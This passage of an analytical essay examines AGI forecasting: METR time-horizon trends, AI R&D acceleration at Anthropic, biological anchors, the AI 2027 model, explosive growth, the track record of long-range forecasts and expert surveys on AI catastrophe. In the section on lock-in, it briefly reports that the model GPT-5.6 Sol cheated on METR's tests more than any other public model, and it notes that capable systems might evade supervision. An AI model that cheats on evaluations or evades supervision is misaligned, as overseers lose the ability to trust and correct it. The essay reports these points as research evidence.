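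Evidence from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points the other way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate was a doubling, with a range of 1.3 to 3, and it attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

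Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR is confident that faster growth in the computation used to train models did not cause the acceleration. But Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it.

Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, yet progress only about doubled. They may have overestimated the benefit, or something else, such as the time experiments take, may be holding research back. Models of future progress depend heavily on how much research speeds up as AI does more of it, and these figures leave that very uncertain.

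### Biological anchors

Before there was a measured trend in time horizons, the most influential forecast of advanced AI was *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Starting from the human brain, Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, then when someone would be able and willing to pay for it.

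Cotra estimated the computation using several biological comparisons. If a brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second, a person performs around $10^{24}$ in the first 30 years of life. That suggests a low estimate, since a child learns to think with roughly that much. A high estimate, about $10^{41}$, is the computation done by all nervous systems over the history of evolution. Cotra put most weight on estimates in between, for which she assumed an AI model about as large as a brain and used machine-learning results to work out how much training it would need. Those estimates depended heavily on whether the model could learn from tasks that last seconds or needed ones that last months or years.

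She then assumed that computing would halve in price about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to a limit. Together, these trends double the effective computation available for a training run about 1.3 times a year. Each extra factor of ten in the requirement therefore makes the forecast date about two and a half years later, or more once spending reaches its limit. The low and high estimates differ by 17 factors of ten, which amounts to more than 40 years of progress.

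Cotra's central estimate was around 2050. In a 2022 update she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that automating AI research might be enough to transform the world, and that systems might need less training on long tasks than she had assumed.

Algorithms also seem to have improved faster than she assumed. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. Using that rate in the calculation above, with everything else unchanged, cuts the delay for each factor of ten from 2.5 years to 1.4. The choice of biological comparison would still move the date, but by much less.

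Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that evolution and AI researchers use computation so differently that the amount one needed is almost no guide to the amount the other will need. This objection is strong against the specific dates but weaker against the more general idea that more computation makes AI better, which has held up well since 2020. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues count trends in computing among the inputs with real predictive value. They also note that nobody has independently validated the influential models.

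Compute-based models, prediction markets and expert surveys have all moved towards earlier dates, which Sarma and colleagues find significant. But the forecasters behind them all saw the same new chatbots and read the same charts, so their forecasts are far from independent.

### The AI 2027 model

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes AI automating its own development within a few years. An accompanying timelines model estimated when AI companies would have a "superhuman coder", a system that could do the work of their best programmers faster and more cheaply. One version extended the trend in METR's time horizons. Another estimated when AI would do very well on a research benchmark, then added time for each difference between the benchmark and real work. Both ran many simulations, and most of the inputs came from the forecasters'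 own estimates.

The time-horizon version gave a large share of its weight to a superexponential trend, in which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes time $T$, then all the doublings together take

$$T(1+0.9+0.9^2+\cdots)=10T.$$

If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, so any required number of doublings will have happened by then.

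The pseudonymous blogger titotal attacked this assumption in *A Deep Critique of AI 2027's Bad Timeline Models* (2025), arguing that it had little support and that the curve fitted past data poorly. Because the doublings get so fast, the result also depends surprisingly little on how good AI is today. Take a horizon of one hour, a first doubling of four months, and a target of one working month:

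| Starting horizon | Time to target at a constant doubling time | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 months | 22 months |
| 3.6 seconds | 69 months | 34 months |

Making the AI a thousand times worse at the start adds more than three years under the ordinary exponential but only one year under the superexponential.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, agreed with some of the criticisms and revised the model, but he and his colleagues defended the superexponential. They argued that an AI system that could do every task people can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon, which an ordinary exponential never reaches. They also thought that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks might require fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks.

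This is a good argument that the trend must steepen if AI is ever to match people at tasks of all lengths. It does not show that the steepening has started, or that 10% is the right amount. The date depends largely on both, and in 2025 there was too little data to estimate either. In December 2025 the group published a new model that put full automation of coding roughly three years later than the old one had. The group attributed most of the change to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

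*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded that progress on the things it could measure had been about 65% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. If everything continued at that pace, events that the scenario placed at the end of 2027 would happen in the middle of 2029. The scenario's authors were grading their own work, but their predictions were at least precise enough to grade. Most of what makes *AI 2027* alarming comes later in the scenario, so this result is evidence about the starting speed and hardly tests the predicted acceleration.

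By November 2026, people were drawing opposite conclusions about the scenario. Naam calculated that it had overestimated the length of real tasks AI could do by a factor of more than 100. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took METR's findings at Anthropic to mean that progress was several months ahead of the scenario. Both could be right, since one compares task lengths and the other the speed of research. But if research can speed up this much while AI still struggles with 20-minute tasks, task length is a poor guide to how much AI accelerates research, and the original model relied on that connection.

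### Whether AGI would cause explosive growth

Researchers also disagree about what AGI would do to the economy. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) defines explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year, enough to double the economy every 2.6 years. Growth in the richest countries has been much slower and fairly steady for about 150 years, but world growth has sped up a great deal over the past 10,000 years.

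Davidson's explanation is that for most of history, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output further. The loop broke when richer families began having fewer children. AI workers could restore it, because a larger economy can simply build more of them. A simple version of the model makes the growth rate rise with output $Y$:

$$g=cY^{\varepsilon}.$$

If growth starts at $g_0$, output becomes infinite after $1/(\varepsilon g_0)$ years. With initial growth of 3%, that takes 67 years if $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and 333 years if it is 0.1. Nobody expects infinite output, so the equation must fail at some point, but people disagree about whether it fails before or after growth becomes explosive.

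In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth, including regulation and shortages of physical inputs. They judged most of these unlikely to be decisive. They thought explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but did not think high confidence was justified.

Daron Acemoglu reached a far smaller number in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of work, that automating 23% of that work would be profitable within ten years, and that automation would cut its costs by about 14% on average. Multiplying the three figures gives a rise in productivity of about 0.66% over the decade.

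Acemoglu and Davidson mostly answered different questions. Acemoglu estimated the effects of the AI he expected over ten years, while Davidson asked what would follow if AI could do nearly everything. Someone who thinks AGI is far away could accept both results. Acemoglu's inputs also came from studies of what AI could do around 2023, so they would need updating if AI can now profitably do much more of people's work.

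A harder objection for Davidson is that the tasks AI cannot do may limit total output, an idea that Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones develop in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). Suppose every product needs many kinds of work in fixed proportions. If AI took over 80% of working hours and everyone moved to the remaining 20%, output could rise only five-fold. Ten years of 30% growth would multiply output by about 14, so AI would have to take over about 93% of the work in that time. If AI took over all the work, this limit would disappear, though land, energy and the time needed to build things might still limit output.

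Whether AI can do all work or only 90% of it could matter more to growth than how well it does that 90%. METR's finding that models lag on judgement is relevant here, although nobody knows how much of the economy depends on tasks that require it.

### From capability to lock-in

Suppose the trend continues for five years and removes all doubt that AGI will arrive. If each of the five premises had an 80% chance beforehand, the chance that all five hold rises only from 33% to 41%. If each had a 60% chance, it rises from about 8% to 13%. Most of the uncertainty would remain because it comes from the other four premises.

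The speed of progress has some bearing on dominance, because the same lead in time gives a larger lead in capability when progress is faster. If two companies follow the same trend six months apart, the leader's systems have 1.9 times the time horizon of its rival's when horizons double every 196.5 days, and 4.2 times when they double every 88.6 days. But benchmarks cannot show whether a fourfold lead in time horizon on software tasks would let anyone defeat an army, or how long the lead would last if a rival stole the model.

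Greater ability does not make an AI system's goals more stable. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the most capable models METR had tested, and it cheated more than any other public model in the same setup. More capable systems might help an institution supervise its AI, or they might be better at evading supervision. The motive for lock-in depends on what the people in control want, and no test of AI measures that. Its persistence concerns what happens after AGI arrives. METR's record of time horizons covers about seven years, and a million-year institution would have to last more than 140,000 times as long.

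## The accuracy of past long-range forecasts

METR's record covers only seven years, but many older forecasts made decades ahead can now be checked. If they were accurate, that would be some reason to trust new ones about AI.

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed the evidence on the accuracy of forecasts made ten or more years ahead. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, for which he worked, wanted to know how much to rely on such forecasts. His main finding was that it is difficult to learn much of value from past forecasting exercises, and he gave seven reasons.

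Many forecasts are too vague to judge. A 1972 forecast that "the CO2 concentration will reach 380 ppm by the year 2000" is precise enough. It was slightly early. The level was about 370 ppm in 2000 and reached 380 around 2005. A 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988" is too vague, because people can disagree about how accurate a weather forecast must be to count as reliable. Even when a forecast is precise, the statistics needed to check it may not exist.

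Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so it is hard to judge someone who got half of their forecasts right. That is a good result if they were 50% sure of each forecast, but a bad one if they were 90% sure. There is usually no baseline, such as a poll of educated people at the time, to show how hard the forecasts were. Many forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, since nobody planned to check. Few studies can show which methods made forecasts better. Past forecasts may also be too different from the ones that matter now to show how accurate those will be.

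Most of the record Muehlhauser found would look much the same whether or not long-range forecasting works, so it provides little evidence either way. A record of thousands of clear long-range forecasts that did no better than chance would be different, because it would be strong evidence against trusting new ones. Critics who cite famous failures and defenders who cite famous successes both claim more than the existing record can support.

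### Scoring old forecasts

One of the studies Muehlhauser drew on, *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (Fye et al. 2013), came out of a project that scored about 300 technology forecasts. He commissioned a follow-up from the same team that covered longer-range forecasts and more subjects. The resulting study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), took 769 forecasts from 16 reports, including *The Limits to Growth* and the first assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The team could check 435 of them and used 423 in its statistical analysis.

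A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date. A ten-year forecast could therefore be off by up to three years. The carbon dioxide forecast looked 28 years ahead and missed by about five years, so it would count as a success.

Mullins found that every forecasting method did better than an uninformed guess, and that forecasts based on trends did better than expert opinion. Forecasts more than 20 years ahead did about as well as ten-year ones, whereas the team's earlier work on technology had found long-term forecasts less accurate. The newer result is less encouraging than it sounds because the allowed error grows with the horizon, so a 30-year forecast could be nine years out and still count as correct. If success rates are equal, the errors in years probably grew roughly in proportion to the horizon.

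The uninformed guess is a null model, meaning a stand-in for a forecaster who knows nothing. Muehlhauser does not find either study's null model convincing. In a note published by Open Philanthropy, he explains that the follow-up's null model treats every forecast as a prediction of when something will first happen. But one forecast was that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. Comparing that with a randomly chosen date is meaningless, yet the study gave many forecasts of this kind an error of zero years.

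The same rule could make a good forecast look bad. A 1978 forecast predicted that 55.2% of working-age Canadian women would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which is fairly close, but the study marked the forecast wrong because the share had already reached 55% in 1985. With mistakes in both directions, the overall success rate is hard to interpret.

Data from prediction websites have other problems. A forum post, *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, found too many confounding factors to draw a confident conclusion. For example, people may ask easier questions about the next decade than about the next month.

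Forecasts of economic averages are easier to test because the records are long. Lunsford and West (2021), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested how well statistical models would have forecast several countries' economies up to 50 years ahead. For growth in output per person, inflation and growth in labour productivity, several models gave 68% intervals that contained the true value roughly 68% of the time in the median country. So forecasts can be well calibrated over half a century, though their intervals may still be too wide to be useful. Nobody has long records of AGI from which to build a similar model.

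### Twenty-five-year forecasts in world politics

The most informative long-range record comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began collecting experts' political forecasts in the 1980s. According to Muehlhauser's notes for Open Philanthropy, the forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes one or two years ahead, and about 13% further ahead, usually three to five years. They were not very informative at either range, and their accuracy fell only modestly, though people often cite Tetlock's 2005 book for the claim that experts' accuracy falls towards chance within five years.

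In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, the last of which came due in 2022. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered similar questions, along with 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede. The researchers counted people as specialists if they had worked or written on the subject. Specialists on proliferation made up 4 of the 13 people in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997, and 9 of the 34 were specialists on borders.

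Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to three commentators, report each group's AUC, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Forecasts | AUC at 5 years | AUC at 25 years | Average 25-year forecast for events that happened | Average 25-year forecast for events that did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 | 72% | 9% |
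| Proliferation, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 | 52% | 13% |
| Borders, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 | 37–41% | 14% |

The specialists' accuracy on proliferation hardly fell with time, and their lead over the generalists grew. Of the events to which specialists gave a probability above 50%, 23% did not happen, compared with 45% for generalists. On borders, specialists did no better than generalists, and accuracy fell much faster than on proliferation. Even so, both groups' 25-year forecasts scored slightly better than a forecast that gave every border question the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in 1997.

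### How easy were the questions?

To give forecasters a fair chance, Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly. They warn that the samples were small and that people spent only about a minute on each country. The two lowest answers available were 0% and 10%, and 65% of all answers were 0%. A sceptic could say that many of the questions were easy, since any newspaper reader knew, for example, that Sweden was not about to build a nuclear weapon.

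A high AUC does not fully answer this objection. The study covered 23 candidates across the two years, and three of them, India, Pakistan and North Korea, became declared nuclear powers. Among the other 20, specialists gave Iran an average of 52% and Iraq 37%, but no more than 6% to any of the other six countries with separate figures, and an average of 4% to the remaining 12. Someone who ranked the five main suspects above the rest, but in random order, would have an average AUC of 0.95. Most of the specialists' 0.97 could therefore come from knowing whom to suspect. The generalists knew less about this, but it is easier than knowing which suspects will succeed.

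Tetlock and colleagues reply that specialists still did better on the hard cases alone. Their narrowest set of hard cases contains only the three countries that did go nuclear, so anyone who gives higher probabilities will score better on it, even someone who gives every country a high probability. Specialists also did better on a fairer test that added Iran, and then other states that worried intelligence agencies. But the whole result depends on three countries, and two of them were closely linked, since Pakistan's tests in 1998 followed India's. If the crisis in South Asia had gone differently, specialists would have given probabilities above 70% to two events that never happened.

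In the closest case, Iran, specialists thought a bomb slightly more likely than generalists did, so their forecasts on that question were slightly worse. When the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had been a nuclear power from 2008, the specialists' overall lead grew from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. When they also assumed that Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had followed Iran, everyone's errors became much larger, but the lead shrank only to 0.36. Tetlock and colleagues are less confident in their reply, where they write that a chain reaction in the Arab world and beyond would quickly erase the lead. The specialists' success therefore depends on nuclear weapons having spread to very few countries, not on Iran alone.

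The 1997 group also estimated the chance of nuclear war. Specialists on proliferation gave 11% for the next 25 years and generalists gave 18%. There was no nuclear war, so the specialists scored better, but they may just have been lucky. Even if the true risk had been 5% a year, there would have been a 28% chance of no war in those 25 years. For the next 100 years, the two groups gave 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had done better at 25 years would not change the estimate much. Nobody can score the 100-year forecasts until 2097, and the wait is similar for the longest forecasts in a later tournament on existential risk.

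### Causal regularity

Specialists had an advantage in forecasting nuclear proliferation but not border changes. According to Tetlock and colleagues, Treisman (2024) explains this in *What is predictable?* by "causal regularity". Expertise helps most when events have causes regular enough to learn but not so regular that everyone can see them. To build a bomb, a country needs certain materials and skills, and its leaders have to want one enough to accept sanctions. Tetlock and colleagues suggest turning such conditions into a checklist for generalists. Borders change for many reasons, and the reasons in Sudan have little to do with those in Ukraine.

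Treisman also argues that the distant future can be easier to predict than the near future. In his example, economic development might make a country much more likely to become democratic eventually, while the year in which it happens depends on an event such as a strike or a death. MacAskill's comparison of history to a roulette wheel relies on the same idea.

This account came after the results, which weakens it. It fits proliferation and borders, but those are only two subjects, and to be useful it would have to identify predictable subjects in advance. In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, Poast suggests a competing explanation: proliferation is so technical that generalists miss important facts and overestimate how easy it is to build a bomb, while border disputes are easier for them to understand. If so, the specialists' lead partly reflects how little the generalists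 knew, but this would not explain why border forecasts were less accurate overall.

Poast also argues that good forecasts are usually conditional. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to instability, but he assumed that NATO would dissolve. NATO expanded instead. Poast calls the forecast quite accurate, which seems too generous, because nobody knows what would have happened without NATO. Many claims about lock-in are also conditional. If AGI never arrives, the claim that AGI would make lock-in feasible will be untested rather than wrong.

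### Futurists

Professional futurists have made many more long-range predictions than Tetlock's experts, usually about technology. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000* listed 100 innovations as very likely by the end of the century. A panel of eight experts later judged about 45% of these predictions accurate. Direct satellite broadcasts to homes were among the best predictions, and human hibernation was among the worst.

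Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. The two wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates in their main list. They gave odds as high as 5 to 1, or 83%, for a second list of less likely innovations, so they presumably thought the items in the main list were likelier than that. Some of this is interpretation, since they also denied that they were trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. But if Muehlhauser has understood them correctly, their record is poor and not just uninformative, because their stated confidence can be compared with the results.

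Karnofsky was more positive in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He commissioned a study of predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Asimov did fairly well and Heinlein did badly. Karnofsky concluded that the record gives no reason to dismiss all long-range predictions, though he did not claim that they are usually right.

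The programmer Dan Luu was much harsher in *Futurist Prediction Methods and Accuracy* (2022). He thought other people had scored futurists too generously, and he looked at the reasoning behind the futurists' predictions. Those who applied one big idea, such as exponential progress in computing, to every subject tended to do badly. People who knew a subject in detail and learned from their mistakes did better.

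Estimates of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's accuracy vary widely with the scorer. He judged 86% of his own predictions for 2009 correct, volunteers organised by the researcher Stuart Armstrong put the figure at about 42%, and Luu gave him about 7%. They did not all score the same predictions, but the gap is far too large for a single percentage to mean much. Even an agreed figure of 42% would be hard to interpret without knowing how surprising the predictions were, because the fewer people who expected them to come true, the more impressive that score would be.

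Arguments about lock-in often apply one big idea to many subjects, so Luu's finding about reasoning is a reason to be cautious about them. The finding is fairly weak evidence, though, because he judged both the reasoning and the results, and his view of one could have affected his view of the other.

### Early predictions of AI

Predictions of human-level AI have a bad reputation. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote that machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do within twenty years. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, examines 95 predictions, going back to 1950, that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and newer predictions were similar to ones that had already failed.

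A forecaster who always answers "about 20 years" provides no information about the date, even if AI arrives 20 years after one of those answers. The similarity between experts' and non-experts' forecasts is also a bad sign, because in Tetlock's study specialists who knew something useful gave different answers from everyone else.

Failed predictions of AGI are less informative than they look. As long as AGI has not arrived, every prediction whose date has passed must have been too early, and predictions of later dates cannot yet be counted as successes. Suppose half of all forecasters in 1970 had predicted that AGI would arrive in 1990, and the other half had predicted 2060. By 2012, every prediction that had come due would have failed, even if AGI does arrive in 2060.

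Early forecasters also had little data. Simon had no equivalent of METR's time horizons and could not measure how performance grew with computing power. Forecasters today have both kinds of measurement, so his mistake is only modest evidence that their forecasts are wrong. It is stronger evidence that leading researchers' confidence in a forecast is not enough to make it reliable.

### Which premises resemble proliferation?

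AI capability has some of the features that made nuclear proliferation predictable. Training a leading AI model requires chips, electricity and a lot of money, all of which outsiders can track. But several countries already had the bomb by 1988, so Tetlock's specialists knew what it took to build one. Nobody has built AGI, and researchers disagree about what is missing. A closer comparison might be forecasting the first atomic bomb. In 1933, 12 years before Hiroshima, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine".

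Whether AI systems can keep stable goals may also depend on regular causes, so that the same training would reliably produce the same result. But forecasters can use these causes only after someone discovers them, and researchers do not yet know how an AGI's goals would form. If they found out, forecasting whether AI systems can keep stable goals could become much more like forecasting proliferation.

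Dominance looks more like border change, because it depends on wars, alliances, leaders and accidents, and an actor could gain or lose control in many ways. Dominance would be easier to forecast if control depended on one scarce thing, such as a type of chip that only one company could make.

The persistence of a locked-in regime also resembles border change, because a rebellion, a disaster or a rival could end the regime. In Tetlock's study, errors grew about 2.5 times as fast for border forecasts as for proliferation forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues extended the trend and projected that border forecasts would become no better than a coin toss shortly after 50 years, but they based that curve on only three forecast horizons. The forecasters also tended to underestimate how risk accumulates. A constant 10% risk every five years becomes 41% over 25 years, but most forecasters who put the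 risk at 10% or more for the first five years put it too low for 25 years. The same mistake would make a regime seem far more durable than it was.

Defenders of lock-in claims can reply that AGI would remove most of the ways a regime could end, making its persistence much more predictable. This is possible, but it rests on the theoretical argument about error correction and defence, and the record of past forecasts cannot confirm it.

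Specialists on nuclear proliferation had to judge states' motives, among other things, and did so better than generalists. According to Tetlock and colleagues, Etel Solingen thinks that generalists relied too much on the general theory that, in a dangerous world, states that can build nuclear weapons eventually will. In 1963 President Kennedy suggested that there might one day be 25 or more nuclear powers, but by 2023 there were nine. Countries such as Japan could have built a bomb and chose not to, which is a good reason not to assume that whoever can lock in a regime will want to.

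However, restraint by most actors makes less difference to lock-in than to proliferation. Suppose 20 actors get the chance to lock in their values, one after another, and each has a 5% chance of doing so. A forecaster who predicts "no" every time will probably be right about almost all of them, but there is still a 64% chance that at least one actor will lock in its values.

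## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

Nobody can yet score long-range forecasts about AGI, so many arguments rely on expert judgement. Some researchers have surveyed thousands of people who work on AI, and others have brought together small groups with opposing views to see whether argument changes their minds. Most of the questions are about when AGI will arrive or whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so the answers are more relevant to the premise about capability than to the other four premises.

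### The AI Impacts surveys

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. It invites researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences to take part. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first survey, which contacted 1,634 authors in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

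The main question is when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *AGI and Lock-in* defines AGI similarly. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each respondent's answers, average the curves and report the year when the average curve reaches 50%.

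Other respondents estimated when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions tell people to ignore whether anyone would actually adopt the machines. The two sets of answers have been far apart in every survey:

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
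|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports the project's latest survey, which ran in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the project sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. The answers were more than 18 months old when published, and when respondents gave them, no released model had a task time horizon close to the 320 minutes that METR later measured for Claude Opus 4.5.

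### Framing effects

In 2023, the forecast date for automating all occupations was 69 years later than the date for automating all tasks. It should not have been later, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop staff and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon may bring to mind obstacles that the words "every task" do not. Only the tasks question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, but this difference seems unlikely to explain most of the gap.

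Forecasts of when machines will be able to do every task also depend on the form of the answer. Half of the respondents said how many years it would take for the chance of this to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance of it happening within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The 50% date was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second.

The results also depend on how analysts process the answers. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the tasks and occupations questions from 2023, fits more flexible curves and takes the median of people's curves instead of the mean. This gives a 50% date of 2073. With the project's usual method, the tasks curve reaches 50% in 2047, but the occupations curve does not reach 20% until 2051. Someone who wants the probability of AGI by 2047 can therefore get either 50% or less than 20%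 from the same survey. In an argument that multiplies the probabilities of five premises, including this one, that choice changes the result by a factor of more than 2.5.

Looser definitions move the date even further. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll in which 22.3% of 103 researchers said that AGI already exists. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is much less demanding than requiring it to do every task. The sample was small, but the result illustrates that a date for "AGI" means little without a definition.

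### Estimates of catastrophe

AI Impacts also asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, and the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. Portfolio combines responses to that question and two variants, and reports that 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

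One of the 2023 variants asked only about catastrophes caused by people being unable to control advanced AI. The median answer was 10%, twice the median for the general question. The two medians cannot both be right, because the general question covers loss of control as well as other ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent contradicted themselves.

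AI Impacts' *FAQ* takes a more favourable view. In 2023 the project asked about outcomes like extinction in four different ways, and it considers the result robust because the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth. This is fair evidence that small changes in wording make little difference, but Grace and colleagues cite a study in which a larger change to the question made college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differ by a factor of nearly a million. People gave far lower numbers after seeing the odds of some rare events.

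AI researchers are more used to probabilities and may be less easily swayed. Grace and colleagues also found that respondents who had thought more about the risks of AI gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. If high estimates came only from inexperience with rare events, one would expect the opposite, but the pattern could also arise because people who are already worried spend more time thinking about the risks.

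Portfolio describes another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. This is consistent with a median estimate of 10%, since a researcher can give catastrophe a one-in-ten chance when asked about it and still worry more about misinformation.

### Who answers

With a 10% response rate, the people who didn't reply could easily change the result. If they were half as likely as the respondents to give catastrophe a probability of at least 10%, the share among everyone invited would be about 28%, compared with 51% of respondents.

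Grace and colleagues tried to limit this problem by paying participants and saying little about the subject in the invitation. They found that most groups responded at similar rates, and that only about 10% of respondents had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI. People with strong existing worries about AI therefore probably did not dominate the sample, though respondents may still have differed from non-respondents in ways nobody measured.

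Self-selected samples can be far less representative. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of an event at Harvard nearly the same question about extinction. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40 to 60% range, compared with 5% among researchers in 2023. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced since 2023, but much of the gap probably reflects who goes to such events.

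Earlier surveys of experts had a similar problem. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a well-known survey in 2012 and 2013. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that 72 of the survey's 170 respondents came from a conference on AGI, and that this group was the most eager to take part. Only 29 respondents were among the 100 most-cited AI researchers. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences and found that every forecast differed significantly by conference. People at the conference on human-level AI expected it sooner and were less uncertain.

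The AI Impacts surveys may be biased in the other direction. Leading AI companies now publish less at the conferences from which the project draws its sample, so the sample probably includes too few of their staff. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, in which academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at AI companies. Company researchers see unreleased models and have better information about the next year or two. They may also have joined those companies because they already expected rapid progress, and many of them will make money if investors expect it too. Surveying more of them would not settle how much weight their views deserve.

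### The persuasion tournament

Surveys record opinions but don't show whether people would keep them after hearing the other side. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to find out. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. Some participants were specialists in various threats to humanity. Others were "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records in earlier tournaments, where most questions were about the next year or so.

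Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with people from their own group, and later in mixed teams. Finally, the mixed teams read other teams' arguments. Participants could win money for accurate short-range forecasts and for persuasive explanations. The organisers could not reward accuracy about the year 2100, so for long-range questions they rewarded people for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts.

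Grace and colleagues give the median estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1–4.03% |
| 15 general experts on existential risk | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

The AI experts' median of 3% is about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%, but the experts' figure is very uncertain because there were few of them. Moving from the lower estimate to the higher one requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 8. After four months of discussion, neither group had changed the other's views much.

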